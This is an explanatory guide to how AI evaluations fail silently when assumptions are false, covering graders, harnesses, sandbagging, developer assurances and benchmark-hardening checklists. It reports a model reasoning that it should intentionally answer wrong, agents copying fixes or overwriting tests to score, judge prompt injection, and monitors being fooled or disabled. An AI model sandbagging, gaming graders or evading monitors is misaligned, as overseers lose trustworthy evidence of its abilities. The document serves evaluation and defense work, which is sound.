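# When an AI evaluation rests on a false assumption: finding the failure, correcting the results and reporting it

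## What an evaluation takes for granted and why its failures can go unnoticed

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system an input, applies a marking rule to the output, and reports the result. Developers rely on evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and governments and customers rely on them to judge what a model can do and what harm it could cause. The typical evaluation used to be a list of questions with an answer key. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. These tests need a lot of supporting software. The evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and a published claim about it, including the tasks, the software that runs them, the grading, the statistics and the interpretation.

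Every part of a pipeline depends on assumptions that evaluators rarely check on each run, such as that the test machine holds no copy of the answers or that the model is making an effort. An assumed property is an assumption of this kind about the model, the environment, the grader or the data. It must be true for the result to mean what its publisher thinks it means. When it is false, the pipeline usually keeps running and produces an ordinary-looking number.

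### One evaluation, from task to published claim

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a simple coding task in which an agent must fix a security hole that lets people into a web application when the password field is empty. Automated tests then try to log in with an empty password and with no password value at all, and the application must refuse both.

The harness is the software that runs the tasks, hosts the environment, records the runs and calls the grader. It starts a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with the application's code inside and gives the agent the task description. The agent consists of the model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and loop that let the model act. The agent reads files, edits them, perhaps runs some tests, and stops. The grader, which can be code, another model or a person, marks the run as passed or failed.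 The harness keeps a transcript of the instructions, the model's output, its tool calls, the environment's replies and the grade. Evaluators repeat this over many attempts and many tasks, average the results and publish a pass rate of, say, 70%, from which readers conclude that the model can repair security holes.

| Part | Its job in the login example | Property assumed there |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Describes the hole and the repair wanted | A competent engineer could pass from the description alone |
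| Environment | Holds the application's code | It contains no solution and no leftovers from earlier attempts |
| Scaffold | Gives the model a file editor and a way to run tests | It does not hold the model back |
| Model | Writes the repair | It is trying to succeed |
| Harness | Runs and records the attempt | It can tell a broken machine from a failed attempt |
| Grader | Tries the two forbidden logins | The tests pass when the hole is closed, and only then |
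| Statistics | Averages the marks | The attempts are independent and the tasks are a fair sample |
| Interpretation | Turns a pass rate into a claim about skill | The skill carries over to other people's code |

### What a score stands in for

Evaluators cannot measure "skill at repairing security holes" directly, so they use the pass rate as a proxy measurement. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of inference from score to capability, and from capability to usefulness in the real world. Internal validity concerns the step from score to capability, and means that agents with high scores have the skill and agents with low scores lack it. External validity concerns whether agents can still use the skill outside the test.

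An agent that passes the login task by copying the repair from the project's version history undermines the test's internal validity. If the agent instead writes a genuine repair that is too messy for any maintainer to accept, the test has still measured what it was meant to measure, and the problem is with external validity. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs. Whether a problem is internal or external also depends on the claim. A spending limit that stops an agent halfway is an internal problem if the claim is about the model's general skill, but an external one if the claim is about that model under that limit.

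*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) gives two conditions for inferring an agent's capability from its score. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Either condition can therefore fail by letting agents pass when they shouldn't or by making them fail when they should pass.

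The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This guide, from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, so a convenient proxy can replace what they wanted to measure.

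### Four kinds of assumed property

Some assumptions concern the environment, which includes everything the agent encounters during a run, such as the task description and the scaffold. One is that each attempt starts from a clean environment. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading version history left by previous attempts. Another assumption is that a test machine has no route to the internet, which proved false in several incidents in 2026.

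A grader can apply a different rule from the one the agent was given. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks misconfigured in this way in its own benchmark. Agents were told to reach a stated score threshold, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

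The third kind of assumption concerns the model. Evaluators usually assume that the model is trying to do well, but Kirgis and colleagues reproduce a counterexample from OpenAI's o3. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions, o3 predicted a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Evaluators also make assumptions about a model's past, such as that its developer never scored its written reasoning during training.

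The last kind arises in the statistics and interpretation, after the runs have finished. METR's headline figure is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed half the time. In March 2026 METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, although the agents' behaviour had not changed. Errors of interpretation can be much larger. In January METR (2026) had cautioned that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on its mostly software-based tasks. Anyone who treats the software figure as general assumes that this gap does not exist.

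A percentage score can describe a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark or estimate its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the number alone doesn't show which is meant. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates the two. The estimate for the wider population is more uncertain, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

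### Why a false assumption raises no alarm

A silent failure occurs when an assumed property is false but the pipeline raises no error and gives a plausible result. In the login example, a container that fails to start causes an error, and somebody investigates. But if the container starts with the finished repair already in it, the harness returns a pass, which is one of the two expected results. The average over many tasks doesn't reveal the problem either, since any value between 0 and 100% is possible. A shopkeeper can test a scale with a known weight, but people evaluate a new model because they don't know its skill, so they have no true value to compare the score with.

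A wrong benchmark score can look plausible, as happened with CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold (Kapoor 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*). That was in line with known results, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 44% and the best agent on that scaffold had scored 51%. Then an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, reported much better results with a different scaffold, Claude Code, and Kapoor's team confirmed a score of 78%. The team also found that the grader had rejected correct answers in eight tasks, partly over tiny rounding differences, and that a ninth task depended on a dataset no longer online. With those faults corrected, the score was 95%.

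Kapoor's team had wrongly assumed that one scaffold would serve all models about equally well and that their tolerance for rounding was wide enough. The grading faults had little visible effect when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. So an assumption that was harmless for one generation of models can distort results for the next, even if the benchmark has not changed.

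Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, offers a formal definition of this condition. Take a measurement function *M*, which might be a benchmark score, a training loss or a monitoring signal, and a class of failures *F*. *M* exhibits evaluation blindness with respect to *F* if, while the system is failing in that way, *M* gives a reading indistinguishable from a healthy one and no other signal flags the discrepancy. Bajaj turns this into a yes-or-no test. Let *s* be the state of the system and **M** the set of all measurements in use:

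- δ(*s*, **M**) = 1 if at least one measurement in **M** gives a reading outside its healthy range;
- δ(*s*, **M**) = 0 otherwise.

A failing system with δ = 0 is a case of evaluation blindness. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if a further measurement, possible with the available signals but not yet in use, would bring δ to 1. It is structural if no function of those signals could do so. Incidental blindness calls for an extra check, while structural blindness calls for a different kind of evidence. If a solution is left in a container, the blindness is incidental, since a file search would find it. The boundary is less firm than the notation makes it look. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used training library that corrupted training while the loss curves looked normal. The bug went unnoticed until a contributor compared the code with a published specification.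 This blindness is structural only if the specification doesn't count as an available signal.

Bajaj also assembled 50 incidents in which AI systems in use had failed. Fourteen are synthetic composites, and the other 36 come from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and similar public records. In 19 of those 36 (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This is good evidence that serious failures get past monitoring, but it doesn't show how often, because public records overrepresent severe harm and cannot include failures that nobody discovered. Bajaj assigned the labels. A second annotator, working only from the definitions of the failure classes, agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample, but that agreement does not cover whether an alert fired.

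The count also has little to do with evaluations as such. Only five of the public incidents are evaluation failures, and the body of the paper treats that class as silent by definition. Without those five, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) are silent. The abstract instead applies the "silent by definition" label to operational failures, which the body lists as merely slow to surface. One entry in the references also attaches the preprint number of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) to another title. The paper's definition is more useful than its count.

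### Errors in both directions

The airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent plays a customer service representative, both overstated and understated agents' performance. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent should recognise this and decline. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader also accepted an empty reply on these tasks. An agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, while a working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

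Kirgis and colleagues later examined the same 50 airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks solved on all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. It is fair to drop a task whose expected answer contradicts the agent's instructions, but some of the rise may come from how they searched. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, where most of the faults they found would be ones that lower scores.

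Errors that inflate some scores and deflate others can partly cancel in an average, making it look more normal than the scores behind it. Errors also affect some models more than others. METR's threshold tasks penalised the models that followed instructions, which distorted the comparison between models as well as their scores. Whether an inflated or a deflated score is worse depends on how the result is used. An inflated score is worse for a customer choosing a product, but a deflated score is more dangerous when a developer is testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

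### Full marks for an empty submission

*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 long tasks that agents carry out in containers with real tools. As precautions, the designers brought answer files into the container only after the agent had stopped, and reviewers read transcripts and logs before settling on the final tasks. Grading combines (1) rule-based checks, such as whether a file exists and has a valid format, (2) an inspection of what the agent changed, and (3) a language model judge for outputs that no exact rule can mark.

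Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 105 WildClawBench transcripts they had flagged as suspicious. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to summarise a book chapter. It opened the chapter file and then stopped without writing a summary, so the submission was empty. The harness's validity check correctly marked the submission invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

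The false assumption was that an invalid submission cannot earn credit. Shao and colleagues measure the damage by subtracting the score a run would have earned by the intended route from the score it received. With the validity check enforced, the empty submission earned nothing, so the gap was 1.00 − 0 = 1.00, the full scale. The same error would be hard to see in the benchmark's overall average, because one false full mark among 60 equally weighted tasks adds only about 1.7 percentage points, which wouldn't stand out in a total of 50 or 60%. Yet that is more than the 1.3 points between third and fourth place in the results Ding and colleagues published.

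A search for cheating would also have missed it, because the model had not cheated. Shao and colleagues record the model's engagement with the fault as "none". They also describe a fault with the opposite effect in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, where inconsistent sections in one task's configuration can force a score of zero whatever the agent does. Neither case shows how common such faults are. Only six of the 105 WildClawBench transcripts showed any supported problem, and those 105 were not a random sample.

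The empty summary is a silent failure, but it does not quite fit Bajaj's definition of evaluation blindness, which requires that no other signal flag the problem. In this case, the validity check correctly recorded the problem, but the harness still published the perfect score.

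## Listing the assumptions behind a result

Evaluators can only test an assumption if somebody has noticed that the result depends on it. They can find these assumptions by starting from the claim they want to publish and working backwards.

### Working back from "the model cannot do this"

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could take over a small company's computer network without human help. The evaluator builds a simulated network, hides a secret code called a flag on its best-protected machine, and gives the model 20 attempts to find it. All 20 fail, and the evaluator wants to publish the claim that the model cannot take over such a network unaided.

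The next step is to ask how all 20 attempts could have failed even if the model can do the task. The task may have had no working route to the flag, or the grader may not have recognised the flag when the model submitted it. A tool could have been broken, or the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write) could have run out. A safety filter could have blocked the attack commands. The model might have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the tested version might be weaker than the one due for release. The claim assumes that none of these things happened, so the evaluator lists each of these assumptions.

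The evaluator then asks the same question about the evidence for each property. For example, the evidence that the model was trying may be that its chain of thought contains no plan to fail. That only counts if the model would have written such a plan down, which depends on whether its training penalised it for doing so. The evaluator keeps asking until they reach something they can test or something only the developer knows.

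Whether a false assumption undermines a claim also depends on whether the claim is that the model can or cannot do the job. If the simulated network had an open internet connection, the model failed even with extra help, so the claim that it cannot do the job still holds. If the model had succeeded, the connection would undermine a claim that it can do the job unaided.

### Ranking the properties

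An evaluator can rank the assumptions by recomputing the result as if each one were false and checking how much of the claim still holds. METR did something close to this in November 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, assuming that runs in which it cheated should count as failures and that all the tasks were fair. Counting those runs as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Dropping seven apparently faulty tasks instead gave 3 hours 28 minutes, and making both changes gave around 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered even the highest figure far from concerning.

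METR's forecast had less room for error. Its upper estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR argued that models would stay below dangerous levels up to about 20 hours. If that estimate rose in proportion to the 5-hour figure, it would be about 26 hours. The same two assumptions therefore matter a good deal for the forecast, though they matter little for the claim about the current model.

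The ranking can also change from one model to the next. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement and relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Developers don't always make such a ranking clear. One criticism in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was that Anthropic should spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong.

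### METR's checklist for GPT-5

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR concluded in August 2025 that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. METR also thought the model was unlikely to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or be capable of "rogue replication" (sustaining itself outside human control). METR added that these conclusions held with some margin and would probably still hold after some further development.

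METR's tests only partly supported the assumption that the model was not sandbagging. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. But people who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one case it correctly identified its test environment. METR had not used rigorous countermeasures, so it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have faked a poor result. It thought this unlikely because faking one undetected would have required a sudden jump in the model's abilities, in what it had access to, or in how well it could keep its plans out of its written reasoning. METR could not rule out such a jump without information that only OpenAI had.

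METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". The system card summarises examples of the answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the evaluation misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought |
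| There was no reason to expect a large jump in its ability to sandbag or sabotage research | The measured capabilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

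METR's Lucas Sato later said that METR had removed further details and the specific wording of the checklist from its public report, and that this did not affect its conclusions.

The answers raised METR's confidence in its conclusions because, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), they made it less likely that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were misleading. OpenAI reports that METR had "much higher confidence" in these conclusions than in those of earlier pre-deployment evaluations. If OpenAI had in fact trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, the monitor's clean result on 789 runs would lose much of its value, but METR would still have some evidence because the time horizon fits the long-term trend.

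METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and stated that it was assuming OpenAI's answers were true without having verified them. One answer had changed subtly. For GPT-5, OpenAI asserted that it knew of no techniques that drastically improved performance, but for the newer model it asserted that it had shared any such techniques with METR. The second assertion could be true even if OpenAI knew of such a technique. Another line in the new table contained an assurance about GPT-5's reasoning instead of that of the model under evaluation, probably because someone had copied it from the earlier table. An evaluator who relies on such statements should keep their exact wording and note which model each one covers.

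### A register for the network test

An assumption register records each property the result depends on in a form that other people can check. The register below is for the invented network test and starts with the properties that would most weaken the claim if false.

| Property | Evidence for it | Who vouches for it | Test that could refute it | Results that depend on it | Check again after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
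| A working route to the flag exists | A security expert reached the flag from the model's starting point | Evaluator | Replay the expert's attack on a fresh copy of the network | All 20 failures, and so the whole claim | Any change to the machines or their software |
| The grader recognises the flag | It accepted the right flag and rejected a wrong one | Evaluator | Submit both flags through the model's own tools | All 20 grades | Any change to the grader or harness |
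| The model was trying | Readers found no plan to fail in the transcripts | Evaluator | Train a copy on similar tasks and look for a sudden jump in success | The step from "did not" to "cannot" | Each new model version |
| Training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning | A written assertion | Developer | Scan the training records for graders that could read the reasoning | The evidence that the model was trying | Each new training run or better scanning tool |
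| The tested model matches the one due for release, with safety filters off | A version number and a written assertion | Developer | Search transcripts for blocked commands, and repeat some attempts after release | Any claim about the released model | Each new version or bug notice |
| The scaffold and token budget did not hold the model back | Progress levelled off well before the budget ran out | Evaluator | Double the budget and try the developer's own scaffold | Any claim about the model's best performance | A new scaffold or a change in how the model is accessed |
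| The network has no route to the internet | The hosting company's description of its settings | Vendor | Try to contact an outside server from inside the network | Any success, and the safety of other people's systems | Any change of host or network settings |

The evaluator can test some of these properties alone. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked the token budget by allowing up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It also compared its scaffold with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse. Evaluators can find tests for many properties of tasks and graders in checklists for benchmark design.

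A vendor's description of its network can also be tested, so there is little reason to rely on it alone. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner was part of the internet-access incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes automatic tests of this kind, which check that machines on the company's own systems can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to.

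An outside evaluator usually cannot inspect a model's training history, so it has to rely on the developer's word for that row. The evaluator can still ask the developer to run the test that could refute the assumption, and record whether the developer ran it.

The last column needs a specific trigger for review, because "review regularly" is easy to ignore. Anthropic's report pairs each claim its argument depends on with an event that would cast doubt on it. For example, the claim that progress is gradual needs review if a new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The claim that many people can see how the model behaves comes into doubt if fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into a risky deployment.

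Some triggers occur during an evaluation. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it had received four days earlier was final. The next day, METR learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. A register could help an evaluator see immediately which results such a notice affects.

### What a developer's word is worth

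A developer's assurance is stronger evidence if the developer would have answered differently had the property been false. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that no grader read a model's chain of thought during training. A developer that has never checked will say "none did" in either case, so the evaluator's estimate should stay at 90%. If an honest developer first runs a scan that catches nine out of ten such errors and raises no false alarms, and then says "none did", the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 99%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer checked, because even an honest answer adds very little without a check.

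METR sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions, similar to the GPT-5 checklist, and asked it to confirm and briefly explain each one. In its 2025 answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it was less sure than Anthropic that a misaligned goal would show up in the model's reasoning.

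METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers and sought interviews with staff who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence. However, a developer may answer more carefully if its own researchers can read its answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both later learned that honest assurances about training can be wrong. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had received the chains of thought of some recent models during training. OpenAI found the error by scanning past training runs with an automatic detector it had built. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models.

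METR relied less on assurances alone for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it highly robust.

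Part of the argument was that models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors could read what they were planning. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists this statement beside information about the models' architecture, results on four benchmarks with reasoning switched off, and experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be. The other evidence matters because the companies could still have trained the reasoning to look legible by accident. The architecture information also comes from the companies, but a developer is less likely to be mistaken about how its model is built than about what every grader saw.

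METR could test the monitoring systems more directly. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, also revealed new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. An evaluator learns far more from this sort of access than from a written statement that the monitors work.

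The Frontier Risk Report still depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and METR needed a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A register for such a project should list the questions a developer declined to answer, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the developer refused to answer a question or was never asked it.

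A developer that discloses a flaw in one experiment can also lower an evaluator's confidence in its others. METR reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it learned privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

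### Assumptions nobody has thought of

A register can only contain assumptions somebody has thought of, so it may miss the most damaging ones. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe. It claims that the listed pathways and similar ones cover the vast majority of the relevant risk, but not that the list is complete.

Comparing a new list of assumptions with the previous one would catch some omissions. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it noticed that Anthropic's table lacked the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Anthropic's 2025 report had included that claim. If it were false, the case against sabotage at other developers would be substantially weaker.

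METR's checklist also contained some deliberately broad entries. In one, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. The developer's staff know far more about the model than an evaluator does, so their answer may reveal a problem the evaluator would never have listed, but only if they know about it.

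For those problems, evaluators need to compare the whole result with evidence produced in another way. On CORE-Bench, a second scaffold gave a much higher score, which evaluators could notice without having listed the assumption that one scaffold suits all models. The third assumption in METR's GPT-5 checklist, that its results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen, can be checked with the same kind of comparison. The comparison works only if the two results don't share the hidden fault. Two teams that run the same benchmark with the same broken grader can agree closely and both be wrong.

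## Testing the environment and the grader before a run

A control run is a run whose correct result the evaluator knows in advance, so any other result points to a fault in the pipeline. It doesn't need the model under test, because a short script can submit a prepared answer instead. The table lists five control runs for the task of repairing a web application that lets people log in without a password.

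| Control run | In the login example | Assumption it tests | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Submit a repair known to work | The task is solvable and the grader accepts a correct solution | A fail |
| Do-nothing agent | Stop without editing anything | Only work earns credit | Any score above zero |
| Wrong answer | Submit a change that locks everybody out | The grader can tell a repair from damage | A pass |
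| Correct answer in an unusual form | Close the hole in a different file | The grader judges the result and not the method | A fail |
| Blocked connection | Try to download the project's latest code | The agent has no route to the answer | The download works |

The grader in that example only tries two forbidden logins, so an application that wrongly locks everybody out would pass. The evaluator would learn from this that the grader also needs to log in with a valid password.

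### What each control run can find

A reference solution is a known correct answer to a task. If it fails, usually the task has become impossible or the grader is wrong. Without running it, the same fault would look like a lack of skill in the model. Anthropic recommends having one for every task. It also warns that when a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent.

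OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Its graders located parts of web pages through selectors, which identify them by labels and positions in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had stopped working because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. They estimate that this lowered the score of the leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks are 28% of the section, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved all of them. The figure therefore looks more like a maximum than a typical loss.

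In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28 of them. Twelve of the 28 had drifted, meaning that something external, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Cheaper AI auditors agreed poorly with one another about which tasks had drifted, so the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions, which drift had broken in all 12 tasks. A task can still be solvable when its reference solution is broken. Agents passed one drifted task, build-pov-ray, 75% of the time, and only its reference solution needed repair.

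A passing reference solution doesn't show that the task description is complete, because the solution's author may know things the description omits. Anthropic gives the example of a Terminal-Bench task that could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An evaluator can find such gaps by giving the description to someone who hasn't seen the solution.

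A do-nothing agent could score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks because, on the impossible ones, the grader only required the database to stay unchanged. The same flaw affected 6% of the retail tasks. A correct refusal also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader needs a second condition, such as a message telling the customer that the rules forbid the change. Evaluators should check the do-nothing agent's result on each task, because an overall score of 6% could be mistaken for luck, but an empty reply that passes even one task reveals a fault.

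For the third control run, evaluators should choose wrong answers that a weak grader would accept. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a further 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks by listing everything in the database, because the grader only checked for an expected piece of text. In KernelBench, where models write code for graphics processors, the grader varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, overstated performance by 32.5 points because it credited one kind of attack whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had not run.

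The most common problem in Terminal-Bench was disagreement between the instructions and the grader, which affected 16 of the 28 defective tasks. This category includes graders that rejected correct answers and graders that enforced unstated requirements. Five of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired had pass rates of at most 15% before the repair and above 50% after it. The pass rate on one of them, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80%. These five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates across all the repaired tasks.

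When the instructions and the grader disagree, a maintainer can change either one. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader, arguing that spelling out its expectations in the instructions gives away part of the solution. To find unusual correct answers before a run, evaluators can ask several people or models to solve each task independently, then check by hand any answers the grader rejects.

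The blocked-connection run needs to start inside the agent's environment and use the agent's own tools. One goal in CVE-Bench was to make a web application contact a server that it should not be able to reach, and the grader counted any visit to that server as success. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents consistently succeeded at this attack in trial runs. The agents and the server were on the same internal network, so the agents could reach it directly. When the team closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

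Ordinary runs may never reveal an open connection. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's software bugs, NIST found that in two of 498 tasks OpenAI's o3 had downloaded a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. NIST found no successful solutions of this kind from the other four models it examined, so an evaluator who had tested only those four could have concluded that the connection was closed. A refused download is weak evidence that the connection is closed if the download tool is broken, so the evaluator should check at the same time that a permitted connection works.

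### Two checklists for benchmark design

Control runs are easier to design with a list of known faults. Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. In one, SWE-Lancer, agents could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving any tasks.

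*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmarks as a security problem. It reviews known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended task, and sorts the causes into eight classes.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading |
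| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution in local files or online |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code |
| Prompt injection of the judge | A language model judge treats text in the agent's answer as instructions |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains an expected word or number |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than success at the task |
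| Trusting untrusted output | The harness takes the result from a file or log that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

Their Agent-Eval Checklist turns these classes into 30 yes-or-no questions, which the next table condenses into instructions.

| Category | Checks |
|---|---|
| Isolation (6) | Grade outside the agent's machine. Keep answers and grading criteria out of its files. Make tests and scoring scripts read-only. Copy the agent's work out before inspecting it. Confirm that nobody has altered the scoring scripts. If sharing a machine is unavoidable, separate agent and grader with operating-system permissions. |
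| Input handling (4) | Never run the agent's text as code. Read structured data with a proper parser. Restrict any interpreter that the grader cannot do without. Check that output has the expected format. |
| Language model judges (5) | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends. Remove instructions from it. Require a fixed format for verdicts. Judge specific claims or actions instead of whole transcripts. Compare verdicts with rule-based checks. |
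| Scoring (5) | Avoid partial matching on short answers. Try near-misses that should fail. Don't silently drop crashed tasks from the total. Handle commas, currencies and units. Include hostile inputs in the scorer's own tests. |
| Evaluation logic (3) | Send every type of task through the full scoring process. Confirm that the harness really calls its validation functions. Run a do-nothing agent on every task. |
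| Permissions (5) | Grant only what the task needs. Give no access to the controls of the host machine. Limit internet access. Make shared folders read-only where possible. Review permissions task by task. |
| Adversarial testing (2) | Review the scoring code as if the agent controlled each input. Attack the whole pipeline from setup to score. |

Some of these checks overlap, which is useful because any one of them can miss a fault. In the WildClawBench case, the harness called its validity check but still gave full marks to an empty submission. The question about validation functions would have missed this, but a do-nothing run would probably have caught it.

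Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the evaluated agent's output enters the grading. It then searches the code for the eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional code scanners. Finally, it writes an exploit designed to get the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way and may only use information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

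BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the study and reached near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. It reported 219 distinct flaws. The exploits prove that the flaws they use are real, but the total is less certain because it also includes flaws BenchJack identified while reading the code, many of which affect only one task.

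These results show what a cheating agent could score, but most published scores don't come from agents that cheat on every task. BenchJack could exploit nearly all of Terminal-Bench's tasks, while Buchanan and colleagues found defects in about a third. The two findings are compatible because Buchanan and colleagues were mainly looking for faults that cause wrong marks in normal use. But models do sometimes take advantage of exploitable flaws. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the official fixes from version history.

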